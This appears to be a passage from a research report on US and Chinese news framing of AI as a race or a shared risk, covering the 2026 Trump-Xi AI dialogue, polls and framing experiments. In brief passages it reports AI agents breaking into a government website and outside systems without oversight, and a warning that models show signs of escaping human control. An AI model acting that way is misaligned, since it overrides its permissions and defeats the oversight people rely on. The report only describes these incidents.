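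Imbrie and colleagues are unclear about the trend. They write in one passage that the competition frame's share of AI articles increased between 2012 and 2020, and in another that it peaked in 2015, declined and then levelled out. Both can be true if the share was very low in 2012. Their totals allow a rough check of the later years. If the 728 articles with the frame in 2020 were 1.3% of that year's AI coverage, there were about 56,000 AI articles in 2020 and 70,000 in the previous eight years. The frame appeared in 974 of the earlier articles, or about 1.4%. It was therefore no more common in 2020 than it had been on average before, which is weak support for the brief's suggestion that outlets for general readers had "converged" on it.

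The same calculation for killer robots shows a fall from about 0.55% of articles before 2020 to 0.17% in 2020. If the race frame had crowded out killer robots, its share should have grown as theirs shrank, but it did not. The two frames also peaked in the same year. Imbrie and colleagues noted that the 2015 peak for killer robots coincided with a publicity campaign against such weapons, and that a later rise may have come from the short film *Slaughterbots*, so the decline may only reflect fading publicity. One could still argue for crowding out because killer robots' share of the two frames' combined total fell from 28% before 2020 to 12% in 2020.

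Whether one frame seems to crowd out another within articles depends on which articles are counted. In the brief, forty articles used both the competition and gold rush frames. If writers had used the two frames independently across all 125,567 articles, about nine would have contained both, so the frames seem to appear together more often than chance would predict. Among only the 3,207 articles with at least one of the four frames, the expected number is about 356, so they seem to appear together less often than chance would predict. Neither baseline is fair. The full set includes thousands of product announcements, while the smaller one leaves out every policy article that used none of the four frames, which makes any two frames look as if they exclude each other. The brief does not give the overlap between competition and killer robots, but CSET published its search patterns and code,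 so anyone with access to the database could calculate it.

### Which AI risks American outlets report

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, who compared reports of AI harm in 27 countries, also studied American outlets more closely. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they collected online articles in English from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o summarise the harms reported in each article and sort them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. An article could fall into several categories.

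Of the 7,893 American articles that reported a harm, 37.3% mentioned socioeconomic or environmental damage, 31.1% misuse by malicious actors, and 20.0% failures or safety problems of AI systems themselves. That last share was the second highest of the six countries, after Israel's 21.4%. But the safety category includes both the fear that AI could cause human extinction and the complaint that a chatbot's safeguards are easy to break, so catastrophic risk accounts for an unknown part of the 20%.

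Within this category, left-leaning outlets concentrated on AI systems that did not work well enough, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control. This complicates a simple version of the crowding-out claim, since some of the fiercest headlines about Chinese AI come from the American right. However, Allaham and colleagues gave examples of this contrast but did not count them, and only about 460 of the articles came from outlets they classed as right-biased.

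The sample also leaned towards free websites. The researchers downloaded only 31,252 of 178,172 articles, because many of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. They did not code articles for race or cooperation frames. The MIT repository lists the danger that competitors will rush out unsafe AI under socioeconomic harms, so an article warning about an arms race would have been counted in the largest category, along with articles about job losses and pollution.

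Piper and Pearman found that North American articles leaned away from both "cooperation" and "competitiveness" as morals, which also gives little support to the idea that race framing crowds out coverage of shared risk and cooperation. All of these counts end before DeepSeek released R1, so they don't show how often the race and shared-risk frames have appeared together since.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

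In September 2026 the danger from AI became one of the main news stories in America. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and other companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called for companies to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), reposted from the *International Business Times*, reported that there had also been cases of AI acting without human oversight, including an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website.

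The first replies from American politicians framed AI as a race. On Sunday 13 September, President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that would not happen, and said that whoever won the AI race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed guardrails but warned that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quoted both men from Reuters and Axios reports.

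A report of these remarks contains both frames, so a simple count would treat it as evidence against crowding out. Yet both politicians used the race as a reason to regulate lightly. Johnson acknowledged the danger, but his remedy was to stay ahead of China. It would therefore help to record which frame the proposed remedy comes from.

Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give America one. The race frame turns a warning about a shared danger into a move in the contest, which each side believes benefits the other. Amodei's essay did aim to slow China down, which gives the Chinese interpretation some basis and makes Trump's hard to believe.

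Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks of AI. Talk of a race at the highest level did not prevent them from agreeing to cooperate, though it may have limited what they agreed to. At the same summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### One agreement, two official texts

*商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quoted China's commerce ministry as saying that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had held a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic talks in New York. China Daily's English-language *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the same talks on 21 September. Although this was the first dialogue of its kind, officials from the two governments had already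 met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

After the summit each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
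| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The wording is so close that the two governments probably worked from a common draft. Neither passage mentions competition. Both mention risks alongside benefits without saying what the risks are, so they frame AI as an area for cooperation but only hint at shared risk. An agreement to exchange views on "risks and benefits" could refer to job losses or to loss of control.

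The two governments disagree about the name. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the American term, the spokesperson used only 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, according to *The Beijing News*' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Researchers who worry about catastrophe use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he dislikes the word "AI". A search of American news after September 2026 for "super intelligence" as a sign of the shared-risk frame will therefore return many articles about chips and trade.

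### How each press covered the agreement

Some American reporters described the summit agreement as part of a race, though the agreement itself did not. Berkowitz explained the news's importance in Axios by recalling that Trump had said the main thing in the AI race was beating China, and added that the pact acknowledged how serious the competition was. The article also compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" and noted that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it. The comparison fits both the race and cooperation frames, since the telephone was a safety measure between enemies.

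CBS News gave the race much less attention. Its report, written with the Associated Press, said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) was a news flash that gave the terms of the agreement without comment. Two days later, China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That phrase makes the dialogue sound more like a way to develop AI than protection against disaster.

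Two reports of a speech by Bessent in New York on 10 November show how the choice of which remarks to include can strengthen or weaken the race frame. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a repost from Singapore's *Straits Times*, opened with his view that the countries should have no illusions about their differences as they competed for supremacy in AI. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), for Chinese readers, reported that Bessent wanted common goals to come before competing interests. It did not mention supremacy. Both included his plans for an alert channel and for sharing methods of testing advanced models. The Phoenix report also covered a speech at the same event by China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who asked the two sides to make cooperation the main theme. The race frame was therefore stronger in the Singaporean report than in the Chinese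 one.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". It also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a phrase it used only for Trump's part of the conversation. On the same day, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) led with Trump's opposition to global AI regulation. Xinhua left this out, perhaps because Trump had expressed it at the leaders' meeting and not in the talks with Xi.

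Bessent then gave a fuller account on American television. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said the leaders had agreed that major military operations should never start without a human involved. Xinhua's report does not mention weapons, and its line about human control is more general. A broader promise is plausible, since Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is one American official's account.

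In the same interview, Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". But he argued that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which hackers were using in attacks, was for its laboratories to keep their lead. He applied the cooperation frame to weapons and the race frame to hacking, although dangerous models could harm both countries. Reuters put the agreement in the headline and the rivalry in the first sentence. The article included both frames, but a reader could finish it believing the two subjects were unrelated.

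All of these reports covered the talks, so they were bound to mention cooperation. They cannot show how often American articles about a new Chinese model mention shared danger, which would be a much stricter test of whether race framing crowds it out. The articles in earlier sections about Kimi K3, distillation and smuggled chips are not a random sample either, but most of them contained little about risks that both countries face.

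Coverage of other subjects also leaves less space for AI risk. Of the 16 paragraphs in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, one is about AI and another mentions it in a list. The rest deal with trade, Taiwan, drugs, fraud and the friendship between the leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a brief hug and a video of Trump looking out of his limousine window that had spread on Chinese social media. Ng also quoted a consultant, George Chen, who thought agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Leaders who want quick results have a reason to discuss agricultural trade, and reporters cover what leaders discuss.

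### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange no later than November. In his New York speech, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

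The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether the planned AI dialogue also took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or met without announcing it.

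American policy moved in the opposite direction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

### Are Chinese calls for cooperation a shared-risk frame?

Chinese appeals for cooperation during these months often included a complaint about Washington. One way to judge such an appeal is to ask whether it would still describe any danger without the complaint.

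Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (18 September 2026) presents AI as a shared risk that requires cooperation. According to the editorial, the risks of AI are "inherently shared by all humanity" and no country can deal with them alone. It cites a poll in which 93% of those attending a Yale business school event, mostly chief executives, thought that threats to AI safety were real. The editorial also criticizes the US, accusing American companies of using talk of risk to keep competitors out and "certain forces in Washington" of using a "China AI threat" as a pretext for chip controls.

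However, the editorial is vague about the shared danger. It mentions the spread of technology across borders, open-source software and blind spots in global governance, but no accident or particular model. It portrays China only as a responsible power, with its own AI safety framework and its cooperation organisation, WAICO.

Chen's article in the same newspaper four days earlier was more specific, but all its examples were American. Anthropic had found four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and OpenAI had announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. When the chairmen of the two American House committees described the dangers of AI in November, their examples were Chinese models. Each side used the other's products to illustrate a danger they share. Chen chose American examples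 partly because the American companies had published the information themselves, and a Chinese reporter could quote it.

In Chen's article, Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, also told the newspaper that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and that safety and long-term risks were in danger of being pushed aside. Xin was describing policy and gave no counts. Johnson's remarks fit his description quite well, but Trump's agreement to an AI dialogue eleven days later fits it less well.

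Some appeals for cooperation were also tied to demands. *China Daily*'s Chinese-language editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, agreed that dialogue would help manage risk, but complained that America promoted cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. This was a fair description of American policy that month. It also made looser chip controls part of cooperation, so a reader in Washington could see the appeal as a bargaining position. Washington's own offer was open to similar suspicion, because the US wanted a hotline and safety talks while keeping its lead in chips.

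Other articles in Chinese outlets contain almost no reproach. In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue accepted that neither country would stop competing in chips, advanced models or military technology. Zhang proposed one list of forbidden areas and another of subjects for joint work, and asked practical questions, such as how the two governments would decide whether a cross-border cyberattack caused by an autonomous AI system was a malfunction, a crime or an act of state. Zhang argued that stronger AI on both sides makes rivalry fiercer and cooperation more necessary. In this article, the race framing supports the shared-risk framing instead of crowding it out.

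*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, described a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions, and the two sides escalate without either wanting to. Paraná also thought that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because each side assumes that any restraint would let the other get ahead. The article is fairer to Washington than the *Global Times* was, and calls the rivalry real. But both articles appeared in English, for readers abroad.

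A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, whose title translates as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

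*Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members and officials, so its warning is hard to dismiss as a message for Washington. The warning also concerns loss of control, which the *Global Times* editorial barely mentioned. The idea was not new to the party press, since an earlier Chinese-language commentary attacking Amodei's plan had conceded that AI might slip out of human control. *Qiushi* may simply have been following Xi, who was speaking publicly about human control that month, as Party journals follow the leader's themes. Chinese readers who do not read theory journals are more likely to have encountered the subject in September, in articles that accused Amodei of writing a Cold War script.

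## What race framing does to readers and governments

Critics of the race frame say that it changes what the public thinks, that it changes what governments do, and that it could push the United States and China into a real race that at least one of them has not yet joined. They often treat these claims as one, but each can be true without the others. Voters could ignore talk of a race while senators act on it, or the two governments could race for reasons that have little to do with the news. Researchers have run experiments on opinion, but the claims about governments rest mostly on argument, interviews and a few events.

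### An experiment with arms-race messages

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) contains the most direct test of how race framing affects public opinion. For this report from the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda.

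Zhang and Dafoe then divided the respondents at random into four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more. The second group read a nationalist message, which reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior American security official who compared China's plans to the Manhattan Project. The third group read a war-risk message, which warned that the two countries might rush out military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth group read a common-humanity message, which gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could benefit the world if people managed it well.

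Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | Agree: more military AI | Disagree | Agree: cooperate with China | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
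| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, reports a 27% fall in agreement, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. In the center's *Topline questionnaire*, the share who agreed fell by only three points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. The 27% is probably the fall in the average answer. If strong agreement counts as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, the average among people with an opinion fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or by about 30%. Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that the message "slightly decreases" support.

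Even this effect may be a fluke. With three messages and two statements, there were six chances of a significant result, and a roughly one in four chance of getting at least one by luck. The war-risk and common-humanity messages shared a paragraph and differed only in whom they quoted, yet only the one quoting Musk changed people's answers. His warning of a third world war may have frightened people more than Hawking's general warning.

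The nationalist message did not make Americans more eager to invest in military AI, which counts against the fear that race talk quickly makes people hawkish. However, the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of reading a little more race framing, not the effect of the frame itself. A better design would give one group an article about AI that never mentioned China. The groups were also too small to detect modest effects, since a difference of less than about six percentage points in the share who agreed could easily be chance. Finally, participants read only one paragraph, once, which is a poor test of how years of headlines affect people.

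People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China, with a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers. Politicians often treat these goals as alternatives.

More recent work suggests that a short message about AI can change what people want from government. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Because the messages were about the environment, the study shows only that opinion on AI policy can change. Research that links opinion to news is scarce. Of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed, about 31 used survey experiments and about eight analysed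 news media. Almost none of the empirical studies examined artificial general intelligence, the supposed goal of the race.

### Polls in the two countries

In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and only 12% thought the reverse, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 18% rated the countries about equal, and 33% were not sure. Most American officials at the time thought China was behind, so the public may have picked up the alarm in the coverage but not the detail. But Zhang and Dafoe's survey found a similar lean in 2018, long before DeepSeek. Half their sample rated American AI research and the other half rated China's. 53% rated China's above average or best in the world, against 46% for America's. Pew broke down its answers by sex, party and chatbot use, but not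 by news source, so its poll cannot show whether the belief is linked to coverage.

Americans are less united on whether leading in AI matters. In the same poll, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. These differences could reflect what each group reads, or attitudes to China and technology that they already held.

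RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion matched the White House's view of a race, "at least for now". But voters have favored regulation in polls that set it against leadership. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and a majority did (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A month earlier, Semafor's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar result from a poll that a coalition of artists' groups had commissioned. That coalition campaigns for limits on AI, so its poll deserves more caution.

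These results are compatible, since a person can want America to lead and still think safety matters more. Change Research's question included the lobbyists' premise that regulation might cause America to lose its lead. If the race frame strongly influenced voters, their answers to that question should have reflected it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to directly comparing the American and Chinese publics. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People's choices show how much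 each feature mattered to them.

Across the seven countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. Americans clearly preferred safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

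In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international regulation to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Years of race coverage might produce this pattern, but so might the two countries' lead in AI, since people in a leading country have more to lose from shared rules. Lundgren and Tallberg note that studies of trade and environmental politics have found something similar. The survey did not test any messages about a race, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

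Other evidence from China is narrower. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. These students may one day run Chinese laboratories and ministries, but their views are a poor guide to national opinion, and the survey came before DeepSeek's success changed how Chinese people talked about AI.

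### *The New York Times* and American views of China

*Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (Huang, Cook and Xie, 2021) examines a newspaper's slow influence, which a single experiment cannot capture. It uses 267,907 articles about China that *The New York Times* published between 1970 and 2019. Two people labeled sentences in 873 of the articles as positive, negative or neutral on eight topics, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. The study also combined 101 surveys from 1974 to 2019 into a yearly index of how Americans felt about China.

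The best predictors of the index were the share of articles about Chinese culture that were positive and the share of articles about democracy in China that were negative. Together, one year's figures accounted for 53.9% of the variation in American opinion the next year. In 1993, for example, 53.9% of the culture articles were positive and 44.2% of the democracy articles were negative. The formula predicts an index of about 0.24 for 1994, and the survey-based index was 0.22.

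Huang and colleagues call their analysis "neither conclusive nor causal", and there are several reasons to agree. Events can move newspapers and readers together. American opinion of China peaked in 1987 and never returned to that level, and the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would have hurt China's reputation even among people who never read the *Times*. The coverage preceded public opinion by a year, which makes it less likely that the newspaper was following its readers, but a common cause, such as a president's hostility to China, could have reached reporters first.

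The researchers also let the method search for a good fit among eight topics, positive or negative coverage, and different years, with at most 46 yearly values to match. They limited the search to one measure per topic, which lowers the risk of a lucky match but does not remove it. A fair check would be whether the same formula predicts the years after 2019.

None of the study's eight topics was technology, so any lesson for AI coverage is indirect. Stories about Chinese art and food predicted opinion better than stories about economics or government. Readers' feelings about China may depend more on whether they also read about other parts of Chinese life than on how many articles describe a race.

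### Effects on regulation

If many voters would accept stricter rules even at some cost to America's lead, the race frame probably affects regulation mainly through officials, legislators and lobbyists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the frame limits what American lawmakers are willing to regulate and reduces international initiatives to non-binding statements of principle. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that America should beat China through innovation, without "European-style regulations".

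Such quotations show that politicians use the frame to argue against regulation, but not that it changed anyone's vote. Cruz might have opposed the rules anyway and chosen the most popular argument. Lundgren and Tallberg found one sign that policymakers may differ from the public. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. They are the most likely to read specialist coverage of the race, but they are also more likely to own technology shares.

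The best-known evidence about China is a remark made at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Anyone in Beijing who proposes holding back a powerful model must explain why China should wait when Washington has announced that it will not.

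The remark is one anonymous person's opinion, reported secondhand, with no example of a guardrail that failed. The speaker, a Chinese participant talking to an American visitor, also had some reason to blame Washington. And the remark is about a government plan that Chinese officials could read for themselves, though newspapers may have spread its opening line.

### A fiction that could come true

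Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the United States and China are racing to an AI that would give the winner lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. His article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* reaches the same conclusion.

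The Transformer article supports this with Beijing's actions as well as its statements. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think a general intelligence must first learn to act in the physical world.

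Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the fiction that China is racing for AI dominance is dangerous because it could become true. American leaders who believed it might fund a crash programme to win, and Chinese leaders, who had thought of AI as a tool for factories and hospitals, might then start a crash programme of their own.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) had made part of this case much earlier in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which separated the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and warned that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Leicht makes a similar point in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* about the growing habit of treating AI as a national security issue, which many commentators present as inevitable. From the Chinese side, Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and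 the public in both countries see the US-China relationship.

News about who is ahead could play a part in such a spiral. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can count AI the way governments count missiles. Two countries can therefore reach different conclusions about which is stronger, and each may think it would win a war. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks pass on a warning from the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. A headline announcing the end of the American lead because of one coding test is a small example of the same mistake.

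Yet American talk of an AI race with China, which began in 2017, has been slow to bring one about. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had accepted a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race, but denied that one was under way. Nine years of race talk without a Chinese state programme to build superintelligence suggests that rhetoric alone has little influence on Beijing, though its influence might grow as powerful AI gets closer.

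Many of the critics who warn that race rhetoric could be self-fulfilling also attribute China's lack of interest in AGI to its circumstances, which weakens their argument. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale. If circumstances explain China's restraint, American rhetoric can't easily undo it, so the prophecy can come true only if that restraint is partly a choice.

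The effects of race framing are difficult to separate from those of policy. Export controls give China a reason to build its own chips whatever American newspapers write about them. If American officials adopted the controls because they believed in a race, that belief mattered, but Chinese leaders were responding to the controls.

### The case that the race is real

*Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest case against the critics. Drexel accepts that AI could bring catastrophes and that the danger calls for the two countries to cooperate, but thinks China is too uncooperative for this to achieve much, and calls the race "unavoidably already underway". Drexel argues that if the two countries are nearly equal, neither can set standards and each will lower the other's. The United States should therefore, in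 Drexel's view, build the largest lead it can and use it to decide how the world handles autonomous weapons, surveillance and genetic engineering.

Drexel also argues for using the shared-risk frame less. Many poorer countries suspect that safety rules are a way to keep them from using AI, and Beijing has encouraged this suspicion, so American warnings about catastrophe push them towards China. Drexel thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of risk, and concludes that spreading American AI may do more for safety than a limited agreement with Beijing would.

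Others take the rivalry as given. In 2025 RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned papers on the subject. The summary of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AGI approaches. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could even make relations between the powers more stable. A review of 62 publications on an "AI cold war" by He and Heeks found that those who accept the idea point to real military investment on both sides. The Chinese armed forces are working towards what they call "intelligentized warfare", and the Pentagon has given large contracts to American technology companies. One strategist cited in the review compares American complacency to that of the Royal Navy, which dominated the seas but fell behind on aircraft carriers.

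Both governments have also said they want to lead. China set out this goal in 2017, and Pew Research Center quotes President Trump as saying that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Reporters who left out such statements would mislead their readers, and the possible bad effects of a frame are not a reason to suppress a true story.

This defence covers a competition to lead in AI, which almost nobody denies, but not a race to superintelligence. There is much less evidence that China is in a race of that kind, and a newspaper that reports one attributes an American theory of AI to Chinese officials, few of whom have endorsed it. Much of the disagreement between Drexel and Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from using the word "race" for both kinds of competition.

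Analysts still disagree about whether a large American lead would make the world safer. Drexel's own report notes that America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union did not last long, which raises a doubt. The critics on Lawfare add that AI knowledge spreads quickly through copying and distillation, so a country that races ahead often speeds up the countries behind it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating the contest as winner-takes-all makes a conflict over Taiwan more likely. But if China would race whatever Washington did, the United States would lose its lead by holding back and gain little in return.

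### What the September agreement shows about policy

The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, after months of alarm in the American press about Chinese AI, is good evidence against the strong version of crowding out, in which race framing prevents governments from cooperating on the dangers of AI.

The race frame and the plan for talks between the two governments came from the same people in the same months. By May, according to Transformer, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the governments were considering official talks led on the American side by Scott Bessent, who was also insisting that only America should set the global standard for AI. In July, Seth and Quaggin reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that Trump had confirmed AI would be on the summit's agenda, and they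 also described the race as ramping up.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* found that in early 2026 the two governments were not coordinating on AI rules, but that joint research on AI governance had continued through the political freeze and even intensified. In March, for example, specialists from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates its most advanced models.

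The agreement is weaker evidence against a more modest claim, that race framing lets governments talk but discourages them from agreeing to anything that might set them back in the race. Neither side gives up any capability by exchanging views and setting up a channel for incidents, and Washington tightened its chip rules two months later. Both facts fit the modest claim, but they are also what one would expect from two rivals who distrust each other and are making a first agreement, however newspapers described them.

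No one can know how the talks would have gone without the race coverage. They might have started years earlier or gone further, or they might not have happened, since fear of a rival is one reason to want a hotline. Cooperation would face a harder test if the two governments discussed a measure that would slow their own AI development, such as delaying any model that failed a safety test both sides accepted. Opponents in Washington would then have to argue in public that the delay would hand China the lead, and opponents in Beijing could quote the first line of the American AI Action Plan.
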